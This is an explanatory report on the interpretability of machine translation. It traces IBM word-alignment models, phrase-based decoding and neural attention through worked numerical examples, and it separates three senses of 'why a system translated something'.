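# Why statistical machine translation is hard to explain

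## What statistical translation is and what it could mean to explain it

In machine translation, a computer translates text from one human language into another. In statistical translation, the program learns from texts that people have already translated, instead of following rules that a linguist wrote. Some researchers use the term only for systems that came before neural networks. This report uses it for every kind of machine translation that learns from data, because the output of all these systems is hard to explain.

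These systems can now translate very well. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, notes that general tests sometimes fail to distinguish machine output from human translation, but that a fluent passage among seemingly perfect ones may still be seriously misleading. A reader who does not know the original language cannot tell which passage that is, and might reasonably ask why the system translated a sentence the way it did. This question is hard to answer, partly because of how the system works and partly because it can mean several different things.

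### Writing the rules and learning from translations

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a program that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins 2004) describes the program's six rules and its dictionary of 250 stems and endings. The stem *ugl-* belongs to two Russian words, one meaning "coal" and the other "angle". Its dictionary entry listed both English words in that order, along with the code 121, which triggered Rule 2. Under that rule, the program checked the code of the next item and printed the first English word if the code was 221 or the second if it was 222. In one demonstration sentence the next item was the ending *-a*, which had the code 222, so the program printed "angle".

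Before anyone programmed the computer, testers who knew no Russian carried out these steps by hand, working through the sentences with a set of cards. The linguist Paul Garvin, who did the linguistic work, chose the codes because he knew that "of the angle" is *ugla* and "of the coal" is *uglya*. The codes themselves don't explain anything about Russian, and the machine didn't contain Garvin's reason for choosing them, but anyone who wanted to know it could ask him.

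Some translation systems still use hand-written rules. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes a translator for Polish and Silesian, a regional language of southern Poland, with 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammatical rules, which its builders took from dictionaries and scholarly work on Silesian. The system also uses a statistical component to identify parts of speech. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), a listing of the 2026 conference programme, lists 26 papers in the general translation task, one of which presents a rule-based system for Northern Sámi. Silesian and Northern Sámi both have comparatively little translated text for a system to learn from.

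Learning needs an aligned corpus, a collection of sentences each paired with its translation. The classic example is Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament. Members speak in English or French, and translators supply the other language because the law requires the record in both. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) report in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that their group at IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text, along with the corresponding French. The translators had not worked sentence by sentence, so the group wrote a program that matched sentences by their length. It produced about three million pairs, and in about 99% of them the two sentences were translations of each other.

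None of the researchers spoke French. Two of them, Brown and Mercer (2013), recalled in *Twenty Years of Bitext* that they discussed estimation algorithms at project meetings while other groups discussed grammar and meaning, and neither side could follow the other. An anonymous reviewer of their first paper objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". They said they had nothing against linguistic rules, but "We just didn't know any linguistics." They later took a two-week French course and added some grammar to the system. When they added bilingual dictionaries, they treated the entries as more training data. The correspondences between French and English words came from the text, and nobody had chosen them for a reason, so there was nobody like Garvin to ask about them.

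### From word tables to language models

The word-based IBM systems of around 1990 stored probabilities for single words and built translations from them. In an early test on 73 new French sentences from Hansard, with a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words, Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the translations reasonable.

Phrase-based systems, which stored short runs of words instead, took over in the 2000s. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how Franz Och of Google stunned a 2005 workshop with a chart showing that translation quality rose steadily each time the training text doubled. Google Translate followed. Researchers spent years trying to improve such systems with syntax and semantics, but Saphra and colleagues write that Google's was still "a phrase-based lookup table" when it was retired.

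Neural systems began displacing the tables around 2014. A neural network turns text into lists of numbers and puts them through a long series of arithmetic operations, so it has no entry for a word that a person could look up. The systems that dominate now are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and can translate, though they were not built only for that. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry in the 2026 competition, in which a language model writes a series of candidate translations, other model calls compare them in pairs, and the one with the most votes wins. Language models also do some of the grading. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score the output for accuracy and fluency, on the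 grounds that older automatic scores no longer agree well with human judges. It also describes a widely used earlier test as mostly "solved" by the top systems. Nobody has to state a rule of either language for any of this.

### Probabilities, parameters and causes

The oldest systems are the easiest place to see what learning from text consists of. They rely on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. After training on Hansard, the IBM model assigned *le* a probability of 0.610 as the translation of the English word *the*, and *la* 0.178. Roughly, this means that under the model, out of every hundred French words that *the* produces, on average 61 would be *le* and 18 would be *la*.

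Each such number is a parameter, a stored quantity that affects the output and that training can adjust. The model had a parameter for each of the 81 million possible pairs of 9,000 English and 9,000 French words. Training began with every French word as an equally probable translation of every English word, so the table held almost no information about either language. The program then went through 40,000 sentence pairs, used the current numbers to calculate how probable each way of matching up their words was, and computed new numbers from the results. It repeated this many times, and each round made the sentence pairs in the corpus more probable under the model.

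The entry for *hear* shows what this procedure can and cannot pick up. The top translation is *bravo*, with a probability of 0.992, while the basic form of the expected French verb, *entendre*, has a probability of 0.005. Brown and colleagues knew that this happens because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" when they approve of something, while French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

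The table shows an association, a statistical dependence between two things. Where one side of the record has *hear*, the other tends to have *bravo*. An association alone does not show what produces it. Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would change if someone deliberately altered something. A person who knows the custom can work out that if the Speaker banned shouts of approval, *hear* and *bravo* would soon stop appearing together in new debates. The same person would never write *bravo* in a letter about a patient who cannot hear. Nobody could draw either conclusion from the figure 0.992, although it summarizes the record well.

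People easily confuse causal knowledge about the translation program with causal knowledge about parliaments. An engineer can lower the 0.992, run the program again and see the French output change. This teaches the engineer something about what causes the program's output, but nothing about parliaments.

### Three questions in one

Take the French sentence *Je vais prendre la décision*. The verb *prendre* usually means "take", but it has many other renderings depending on what follows it. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1991), in *Word-Sense Disambiguation Using Statistical Methods*, report that their system translated the sentence as "I will make the decision". Why "make"? The person asking might want to know any of these things:

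1. Which stored quantities and steps produced this output?
2. What general procedure has the system learned?
3. Why do the two expressions correspond at all, given how people use them?

The numbers will stand for these questions from here on.

Question 1, about the computation, has a complete answer in this case. The system gives each candidate English sentence two scores and multiplies them. One comes from the translation table and measures how well the English words account for the French ones. The other comes from a language model, which in 1991 was a table of how probable an English word is after the two words before it. The translation table gave "take" a higher score than "make", but the language model gave "make the decision" a much higher probability than "take the decision", which more than made up the difference. Suppose "take" scores six times as high as "make" in the translation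 table, and "make the decision" is twenty times as probable in English as "take the decision". Then "make" has the higher combined score, by twenty to six. If "make the decision" were only five times as probable, the output would be "take".

That account covers one sentence. It doesn't yet let us predict what the system will do with the next one, which is question 2. The system had learned, roughly, to use the most common translation unless the neighbouring English words make it improbable. An observer who saw only this example might suppose instead that it had learned to translate *prendre* as "make" when the object is *décision*. But the same system turned *Je vais prendre ma propre décision* into "I will take my own decision", which Brown and colleagues count as an error. The language model looks at three words at a time, and "take" and "decision" are too far apart in that sentence to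 fall inside one group of three. Both descriptions fit the first sentence, so no amount of detail about it would have shown which was more accurate.

The IBM group then changed the procedure. They had a program compare seven features of the context of *prendre*, such as the word to its left or the first verb to its right, to find which best predicted the English translation. The best was the first noun to the right. The program divided those nouns into two groups, and the system treated *prendre* as a different word depending on the group:

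| First noun to the right of *prendre* | "take" | "make" | "speak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mesure*, *note*, *exemple*, *temps* and others | 0.433 | 0.061 | not among the top four |
| *décision*, *parole*, *connaissance*, *fin* and others | 0.066 | 0.186 | 0.105 |

With divisions like this for 200 French and 500 English words, the number of acceptable translations in a test of 100 short sentences rose from 37 to 45. This procedure is about as easy to understand as learned procedures get, but it is still not the rule a grammar book would give, because the next noun is often but not always the object of the verb. If a speaker puts *avec mes collègues* ("with my colleagues") between *prendre* and *la décision*, the system will use *collègues* instead of *décision* to determine the sense of *prendre*.

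On question 3, about usage, the 1991 paper offers only one sentence: "People make decisions, speeches, and acquaintances, they do not take them." This restates the table's pattern in ordinary English, and somewhat carelessly. British speakers often say "take a decision", and *prendre connaissance* means to read something or take note of it. For making someone's acquaintance, French speakers use a different verb, *faire*. A better answer would be that the noun in "make a decision" carries nearly all the meaning, so each community of speakers can settle on its own verb. French speakers settled on *prendre* and North Americans mostly on "make", and children learn the local habit by hearing it. This explains why word-for-word translation goes wrong in such phrases, and it can be tested. If Canadians started saying "take a decision", a human translator in Ottawa would follow them, but the trained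 system would keep printing "make" until someone retrained it on newer text.

It does not account for why English speakers settled on "make", and perhaps nobody can. It is hard to say how far human explanations of language go beyond summaries of usage, or whether a good enough summary would already be an explanation. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Peter Norvig have disagreed on the second point, and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to name causes. But question 3 clearly differs from question 1. A person who knew neither language could use the tables to check every multiplication behind "I will make the decision" and still not know why a Canadian would put it that way.

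## What word and phrase models learn from aligned sentences

The IBM group took its method from speech recognition, in which a program has to work out what someone said from a recording that could fit several sentences. Brown and Mercer recalled that they first tried it on translation in 1987 or 1988. They treated a French sentence as if it were a distorted recording of an English one. They assumed that the French speaker had an English sentence in mind and translated it mentally, so the program has to recover the English. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues admitted that this is "fanciful at best" as an account of what human translators do, but they used it for the formula that follows from it.

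### The formula

Write *f* for the French sentence and *e* for a candidate English translation. The program should choose the *e* that has the highest probability given *f*, written P(e | f). By Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability,

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

The French sentence is the same for every candidate, so dividing by P(f) doesn't change their order. The program can choose the *e* that makes P(e) × P(f | e) as large as possible. Engineers call this a noisy-channel model, because it treats the input as a message that a noisy line has distorted.

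P(e) is the language model's score. A language model on its own can produce fluent text that has nothing to do with the input. Brown and Mercer described a spelling corrector their group had built with the English half of Hansard. When a colleague typed random letters into it, it produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting."

The language model also supplies much of the word order. In 1990 Brown and colleagues cut 38 short English sentences into separate words and had a program look for the most probable arrangement of each set. It restored 24 sentences exactly and rearranged another eight without changing their meaning. The other six came out as garbage. For example, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our missions research organization has two."

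The translation model's score, P(f | e), is high for any English string that has the necessary words in roughly the right places, even if the string is ungrammatical. To be chosen, a candidate also needs a good score from the language model, P(e).

The program translates French into English, but it uses estimates of the probability of the French given the English. The group chose this direction because their translation models gave most of their probability to strings of words that no French speaker would write. This does little harm when the French sentence is already given and the program only has to compare English candidates. If the program had relied on a model with the same flaw in English, it would have printed bad English.

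### Training Model 1 by hand

The translation model learns from sentence pairs in which nobody has marked which words correspond. If the program had a word alignment for each pair, matching the words in one sentence with those in the other, it could count how often each English word goes with each French one. But it needs those frequencies to work out the probable alignments. Training therefore starts with a guess and revises it in rounds, using a general method called expectation-maximization.

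The simplest of the five IBM models, Model 1, has only one kind of parameter that matters here: t(f | e), the probability that the English word *e* produces the French word *f*. For each position in the French sentence, the model picks one of the English words, all with equal probability, and then picks a French word according to the probabilities for that English word. An "empty word" in each English sentence accounts for French words that have no English source. Adding up all the ways to produce a French sentence of *m* words from an English sentence of *l* words gives

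P(f | e) = ε / (l + 1)ᵐ × the product, over all French words fⱼ, of [t(fⱼ | e₀) + t(fⱼ | e₁) + … + t(fⱼ | eₗ)]

where e₀ is the empty word and ε is a small constant that stands for the probability of the sentence length.

For each occurrence of a French word, training divides one unit of credit among the English words in the paired sentence, in proportion to their current values of t(f | e). The program then adds up the shares over the whole corpus. The new t(f | e) is the credit that *e* received for *f*, divided by *e*'s total credit.

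Take a corpus of two sentence pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*, and leave out the empty word to keep the arithmetic short. There are three French words, so every probability starts at 1/3. These are the shares in the first two rounds:

| Sentence pair | French word | Round 1: "the" | Round 1: "house" or "flower" | Round 2: "the" | Round 2: "house" or "flower" |
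|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the house / *la maison* | *la* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the house / *la maison* | *maison* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| the flower / *la fleur* | *la* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the flower / *la fleur* | *fleur* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In round 1 all the probabilities are equal, so each French word's count is split evenly between the two English words in its sentence pair. "The" collects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for *la*, 1/2 for *maison* and 1/2 for *fleur*. Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities of 1/2 for *la* and 1/4 each for *maison* and *fleur*. "House" collects 1/2 for *la* and 1/2 for *maison*, so each gets a probability of 1/2.

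In round 2, *la* still splits evenly, because its probability is 1/2 from both "the" and "house". But *maison* now has a probability of 1/4 from "the" and 1/2 from "house", so "house" gets twice the share that "the" gets. The counts for "the" are 1 for *la*, 1/3 for *maison* and 1/3 for *fleur*, a total of 5/3, so the new probability of *la* given "the" is 1 divided by 5/3, or 3/5. The counts for "house" are 1/2 for *la* and 2/3 for *maison*, a total of 7/6.

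| Probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *la* given "the" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| *maison* given "the" | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| *fleur* given "the" | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| *la* given "house" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| *maison* given "house" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |

The probabilities for "flower" change in the same way as those for "house". A third round raises the probability of *la* given "the" to 9/13, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The corpus also becomes more probable under the model. Leaving out ε, the probability of *la maison* given "the house" rises from 1/9 to 3/16 to about 0.20, and it cannot exceed 1/4. Brown and colleagues proved that Model 1 cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

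All of this happens because *la* occurs in both pairs and *maison* in only one. The calculation uses no information about grammar or meaning. If the corpus contained only the first pair, the same procedure would assign *la* and *maison* a probability of 1/2 each for both English words, and further iterations would not change those values.

In 1993 the group trained its models on 1,778,620 sentence pairs from Hansard, with vocabularies of 42,005 English and 58,016 French words. There were about 2.4 billion possible word pairs, and each began with a probability of 1/58,016. Only about 1% of these word pairs occur together in a sentence pair, and the rest must end up with a probability of zero. After twelve rounds of training, all but the first using more elaborate models, about 1.66 million word pairs were left, an average of 39 French words for each English word.

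### What Models 2 to 5 add

Model 1 ignores word order. Given "I do not have a pen", it assigns the same probability to *Je n'ai pas de stylo* and to the jumble *Je pas ai ne de stylo*.

Model 2 adds a probability for each link between an English position and a French position, given the lengths of the two sentences. These probabilities can reflect that words near the start of one sentence tend to correspond to words near the start of the other.

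Model 3 adds fertility, the number of French words that an English word produces. "Not" had a 0.735 probability of producing two words, because French normally uses both *ne* and *pas*.

Model 4 places each group of French words relative to the group before it, so that a phrase can move as a unit. The placement probabilities depend on which of 50 classes the words belong to, and a program assigns words to these classes based on the words that appear near them in running text. This lets the model learn some differences in word order. After training, the model gave *développement* a probability of 0.7986 of appearing one place before the French for "government's" and 0.0168 of appearing one place after it.

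Models 3 and 4 assign some probability to impossible sentences, such as ones with two words in the same position, and Model 5 corrects this.

The additions make training much harder. One sentence pair in the 1993 paper, with 23 words and punctuation marks on each side, has about 5.6 × 10³¹ possible alignments. For Models 1 and 2, a mathematical shortcut lets the program add up the probabilities of all of them exactly. For the later models, the program adds up only some of the more probable ones, which it finds with the help of the simpler models.

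A more elaborate model can also make new mistakes. Hansard pairs *Il me semble faire signe que oui* with "It seems to me that he is nodding". Model 1 correctly matches *Il* with "he". The later models match it with "It", because both words begin their sentences and "he" comes much later. But only Model 5 matches "nodding" with the whole phrase *faire signe que oui*. Brown and colleagues could explain each result because they knew what each kind of parameter did.

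### What the first system got right and what its tables recorded

The translation model in the 1990 experiments was essentially Model 3. Of the 73 test sentences, four came out exactly as in Hansard, 18 had the same meaning in different words, and 13 were legitimate translations with a different meaning from Hansard's. The group counted these 35 translations, or 48%, as reasonable. Another 11 were good English but wrong, and 27 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available", where Hansard has "You need all the help you can get." Correcting the output by hand took one of the researchers 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type all the translations from scratch, so the group estimated that the system saved about 60% of the work.

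The 0.992 probability of *bravo* as the translation of *hear* comes from the same year. The fertilities in that entry give *hear* a probability of 0.584 of producing no French word and 0.416 of producing one. The parliamentary shout "Hear, hear" corresponds to a single *bravo* in French, so the model had one *hear* produce *bravo* and the other produce nothing.

Other entries from the 1993 tables also reflect where the text came from:

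- "External" had a probability of 0.944 of becoming *extérieures*, a feminine plural form. The masculine singular *extérieur* had 0.015. The likely reason is that Canada had a secretary of state for external affairs, in French *Affaires extérieures*.
- "Oil" became *pétrole* with a probability of 0.558 and *huile*, the word for cooking oil, with 0.020.
- "Speaker" always produced two French words, and it produced *l'Orateur* and *le président* equally often. Both are titles of the person who chairs the house.

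A bilingual person would know that all of these are correct for Hansard but don't hold for French in general. Brown and colleagues drew the same distinction, writing that the numbers are "not constants of nature". Their 1990 table put the probability of *le* given "the" at 0.610, while their 1993 table, from far more text and a much larger vocabulary, put it at 0.497.

### Why rare words collect false matches

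Some entries don't even reflect parliamentary usage. *But Dictionaries Are Data Too* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) printed the entry for "tundra", a rare word in Hansard. The correct translation, *toundra*, ranked first but had a probability of only 0.233. *Dans* ("in") was second, at 0.097. The most probable fertility was three French words, and there was a 16% chance of nine.

The group wrote that rare words act as "garbage collectors". Moore (2004), in *Improving IBM Word-Alignment Model 1*, showed why with a small calculation. Suppose a sentence contains an English word that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, and a common English word whose translation here is one it gets only 10% of the time. Correctly, the rare word produces its own translation with a probability of 1 and the common word produces its unusual one with a probability of 0.1, for a product of 0.1. But because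 the rare word occurs only in this sentence, training can set its probabilities freely. If it produces both French words with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is 0.25. Training favors these incorrect probabilities because all it does is make the corpus more probable.

Neither a bug in the program nor too few training rounds causes this problem, and more rounds can make the matches worse. Moore added a small imaginary count for every possible word pair, gave the empty word more weight, and replaced the equal starting values with better ones. He trained on 500,000 Hansard sentence pairs and compared the results with 447 pairs that people had aligned by hand. The alignment error rate, which measures disagreement with the human links, fell from 0.298 to 0.215, and the improved version did best after a single round.

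To remedy this, the IBM group gave the program a bilingual dictionary as additional data. The dictionary lists *toundra* as the only translation of "tundra". With it, the probability of *toundra* rose to 0.665, and the probability that "tundra" produces exactly one word rose from 0.144 to 0.855.

### From words to phrases

Word-based models have trouble when several words need to be translated together. The German *es gibt* means "there is", but word for word it is "it gives". Phrase-based systems store such expressions whole. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compared several ways of finding them, using German and English texts from the European Parliament.

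The method that worked best starts from word alignments. In the IBM models each French or German word can link to at most one English word, so the program aligns the corpus once in each direction and combines the results. It starts with the links found in both alignments and adds neighbouring links found in only one. It then collects every pair of phrases whose words link only to each other.

In the aligned pair *une maison bleue* and "a blue house", *une* links to "a", *maison* to "house" and *bleue* to "blue". The program extracts the three single-word pairs, the pair *maison bleue* / "blue house", and the whole expression. It cannot extract *une maison*, because "blue" stands between "a" and "house" and links to *bleue*, which is outside the phrase.

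The probability of a phrase pair is the fraction of times that the program extracted the English phrase together with this foreign phrase, out of all the times it extracted the English phrase. If it extracted the English phrase only once, the probability is 1, even though the evidence is a single sentence pair. From 320,000 sentence pairs, with phrases of up to four words, the system collected about 3.2 million different phrase pairs, many of which occurred only once. Koehn and colleagues therefore added a second score, which measures how well the individual words in the phrases translate each other.

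They also tried keeping only phrases that are units in a grammatical analysis, such as complete noun phrases. This removed over 80% of the table, including *es gibt*, and made the translations worse. Giving the grammatical phrases extra weight did not help significantly either. The system's choices would have been easier to explain if it had used only phrases that grammarians recognize, but it needed the others as well.

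### Weights and search

A phrase-based system combines several scores for each candidate translation, typically including the probabilities of the phrase pairs, the probability of the English sentence, a penalty for changing the order of phrases, and an adjustment for length. Later systems multiply the logarithm of each score by a weight and add up the results. When the only scores are P(e) and P(f | e) and both weights are 1, this is equivalent to the noisy-channel formula, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

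The weights come from a separate stage of training called tuning. *Parameter Tuning*, an online bibliography, lists 47 publications on the subject and credits a popular method, minimum error rate training, to Franz Och in 2003. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes how the method takes a set of candidate translations, works out exactly how the errors change as a weight changes, and picks the values that give the best result on an automatic measure of quality. A tuned weight is therefore whatever value worked best on the sentences used for tuning, and has no meaning in either language.

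Finally, the program has to find a high-scoring translation. *A Survey of Statistical Machine Translation* (Lopez, 2007) describes translation as a series of decisions that rewrite the source sentence piece by piece until all of it is in the target language. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the system of Koehn and colleagues builds the English from left to right, groups partial translations by how many foreign words they cover, and keeps only the best in each group. Keeping a hundred per group was enough, as keeping more changed only a few sentences.

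Dropping candidates during the search can also cause errors. In 1990, Brown and colleagues identified these errors by comparing the score of a wrong translation with that of the right one. The models caused the error if the wrong translation scored higher, while a lower score meant that the search had failed to find the better candidate.

### One translation from start to finish

The following example translates *la maison bleue*. All its numbers are illustrative. The scores are logarithms to base 2, so a probability of 1/2 scores −1, 1/4 scores −2, and so on. The phrase table has five entries that apply:

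| French | English | Probability of the French given the English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *la* | the | 1/2 | −1 |
| *maison* | house | 1/2 | −1 |
| *bleue* | blue | 1/4 | −2 |
| *la maison* | the house | 1/2 | −1 |
| *maison bleue* | blue house | 1/2 | −1 |

The language model looks at one preceding word. It gives "the" at the start of a sentence −2, "house" after "the" −4, "blue" after "the" −6, "house" after "blue" −2, and any other combination −10. The jump score counts how many places the program has to move, forwards or backwards, from where it would be if it went straight on through the French. The weights are 1 for the phrase scores, 0.5 for the language model and −1 for jumps:

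total = phrases + 0.5 × language − jumps

To shorten the trace, the program keeps only the best partial translation for each number of French words covered, and it leaves out the length adjustment and any estimate of the score for the words not yet translated.

| French words covered | English so far | Phrase pairs used | Phrases | Language | Jumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | *la* | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2, kept |
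| 1 | house | *maison* | −1 | −10 | 1 | −7 |
| 1 | blue | *bleue* | −2 | −10 | 2 | −9 |
| 2 | the house | *la maison* | −1 | −6 | 0 | −4, kept |
| 2 | the house | *la* + *maison* | −2 | −6 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | the blue | *la* + *bleue* | −3 | −8 | 1 | −8 |
| 2 | blue house | *maison bleue* | −1 | −12 | 1 | −8 |
| 3 | the blue house | *la* + *maison bleue* | −2 | −10 | 0 | −7, printed |
| 3 | the house blue | *la maison* + *bleue* | −3 | −16 | 0 | −11 |

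The system prints "the blue house". This account completely answers question 1, about the computation. An engineer can also trace the computation back to its data. The entry for *maison bleue* exists because the corpus contains sentences such as *une maison bleue* / "a blue house", and a program can list them. The language scores are counts of English words, and the weights come from the sentences used for tuning. The engineer can easily measure how much each part mattered, too. Without the entry for *maison bleue*, the system would print "the house blue", with a total of −11. It could still produce "the blue house" word by word, but the jumps would add up to three places and bring the total to −12.

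Question 2, about the general procedure, is harder. After seeing this one translation, an observer might wrongly conclude that the system has learned to put adjectives before nouns. If the corpus never has *fleur* next to *bleue*, the table has no entry for the two together. The system then translates *la fleur bleue* as "the flower blue", assuming that "flower" has the same scores as "house" throughout.

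Tuning might not fix this, even if it gives "the blue flower" the higher score. If *w* is the weight of the language model, "the flower blue" scores −3 − 16*w* and "the blue flower" scores −7 − 10*w*, so "the blue flower" scores higher when *w* is above 2/3. If tuning sets *w* to 1, the totals are −19 and −17, but the program still prints "the flower blue" because it has already dropped "the blue" in favour of "the flower", which had the better score after two words. This is a search error by the IBM group's test. Keeping three partial translations in each group instead of one would correct it. Two would not be enough, because the program can build "the flower" both from the stored phrase *la fleur* and word by word, and both versions score better than "the blue".

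So whether the adjective comes first depends on whether the two words appeared together in the corpus, on the weight of the language model, and on how many partial translations the program keeps. An engineer with the whole system could predict its output for any sentence by carrying out the steps. The engineer could also state general tendencies, for example that the system relies on stored phrases and otherwise mostly follows the French order. But there may be no short description that is right about every sentence, because the table holds millions of phrase pairs, many of them learned from a single sentence, and there are as many exceptions as entries. Question 2 can therefore be answered only in part, even though nothing in the system is hidden.

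The trace barely answers question 3, about usage. Someone who asks why English speakers say "blue house" learns that translators have rendered *maison bleue* that way and that "blue" comes before "house" more often than after it. A grammar book would add that English adjectives normally come before the noun and that French colour adjectives follow it, rules that apply to other nouns too. Model 4's word classes come closer to such rules than the phrase table does, because what the model learns about one noun carries over to others in the same class. Yet in the tests by Koehn and colleagues, a system using Model 4 translated worse than one using the phrase table. Neither Model 4 nor the phrase table contains anything about how the two languages came to differ, or about what a speaker would do with an unfamiliar expression.

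Tracing the numbers back to the sentence pairs they came from can help explain them, although critics have objected that systems of this kind explain nothing. An engineer puzzled by the 0.992 for *bravo* can look up the sentence pairs behind it and read the debates. Anyone who has heard an audience cheer will then understand why the two words go together.

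## What neural translation models learn and why it is hard to read

Each entry in a phrase table is separate, so a system can have an entry pairing *maison bleue* with "blue house" and still translate *la fleur bleue* as "the flower blue". A neural network applies most of what it learns about one word to other words used in similar ways. This helps it translate *fleur bleue*, but it also means that the network keeps no separate record of either phrase.

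Balashov (2025) recounts in *Translation in the Wild* that researchers invented the main components within about three years to raise translation scores by two or three points. Almost every other area of machine learning then adopted them.

### Words, encoder and decoder

A neural translator first cuts the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. These numbers are parameters that start out random, and training adjusts them until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

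At this stage *prendre* has the same vector in every sentence. The encoder, the first half of the network, then mixes each word's vector with those of the other words. It does this in several layers, typically 6 to 12, each working on the results of the one before. After the last layer, the vector for *prendre* in *prendre la décision* differs from the one in *prendre le train*. The IBM system of 1991 could use only a few fixed features of the context, such as the next noun. An encoder can draw on any word in the sentence, so it can use *décision* even when *avec mes collègues* separates it from *prendre*.

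The decoder, the second half of the model, writes the translation one token at a time. It uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens written so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a probable token, adds it to the translation and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

### Attention with three words

The mixing happens through attention, a calculation that sets how much each position draws on every other position. In the transformer, the design from 2017 that nearly all current systems use, the formula is

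attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each word's vector by three grids of parameters to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors for all positions, stacked in rows. The query comes from the position that is collecting information, and the keys and values come from the positions it may draw on. To score how well a query matches a key, the network multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. It then divides the score by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, to keep it in a moderate range. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

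Suppose the decoder is translating *la maison bleue* and has written "the". All the numbers here are illustrative. The query for the next word is (2, 0, 2, 0), and *d* is 4.

| Source word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *la* | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| *maison* | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |
| *bleue* | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |

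The first number of the output is 0.090 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.665 × 4 = 2.75, and the second, worked out in the same way, is 1.07.

A real decoder would put this result through many more steps, but suppose that the vocabulary has only three words and that the network compares the result directly with a vector for each word: (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "house" and (0, 0) for "the". The scores are 2.75, 1.07 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the program prints "blue".

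For the next word, the decoder computes a new query, say (2, 0, 0, 2). This swaps the weights of *maison* and *bleue*, and "house" now has a probability of 0.80. The decoder produces the words in English order without a stored phrase or a penalty for jumps. The order depends on the queries, which are computed using parameters trained on every kind of sentence.

Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own parameters, and each is called an attention head. The weights in the table look like a word alignment, but researchers dispute whether such weights explain a model's output.

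### What training asks for

Developers train the network on an aligned corpus. For each sentence pair, the program calculates the probability that the network gives to each word *y* of the human translation, given the source sentence *x* and the earlier words of that translation. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

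In the example, "blue" had a probability of 0.80, which adds 0.22 to the loss. A probability of 0.15 would add 1.90. The program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then changes all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of sentences.

This formula contains a source sentence, the words of a translation and their probabilities, but no dictionary, grammar rules or information about the things the sentence describes. If the network learns to put adjectives before nouns in English, it does so because that lowers the loss, and any other arithmetic that gave the same probabilities would have the same loss.

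The IBM models were also trained only to make the corpus more probable, but their designers decided in advance what each parameter stood for. Throughout training, t(*bravo* | *hear*) stood for the probability of translating *hear* as *bravo*, whatever its value. The designers of a neural network specify the arithmetic but not what each parameter stands for.

### Where the translation table went

A very small network shows what happens to the entries. It has to translate *maison*, *fleur*, *livre* ("book") and *chien* ("dog"). A table would need 16 entries, one for every combination of a French and an English word. The network gives each word a vector of two numbers:

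| Words | Vector |
|---|---|
| *maison*, "house" | (1, 1) |
| *fleur*, "flower" | (1, −1) |
| *livre*, "book" | (−1, 1) |
| *chien*, "dog" | (−1, −1) |

To score a pair of words, it multiplies their first numbers together and then by a parameter *a*, does the same with their second numbers and a parameter *b*, and adds the results. For *maison*, "house" scores *a* + *b*, "flower" *a* − *b*, "book" −*a* + *b* and "dog" −*a* − *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so it picks "house". It translates the other three French words correctly in the same way.

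Setting *b* to 0 makes "house" and "flower" tie as translations of both *maison* and *fleur*, and "book" and "dog" tie for the other two words. Changing this one parameter damages all four translations, whereas deleting an entry from a table would affect only one pair of words. Each translation also needs both parameters, so neither parameter is the entry for *maison*.

Larger networks also have to share parameters among word pairs. The 1990 IBM system had 18,000 words, which form 81 million possible word pairs. If each word had a vector of 512 numbers, the vectors would contain about 9.2 million numbers in total, far too few for each pair to have its own.

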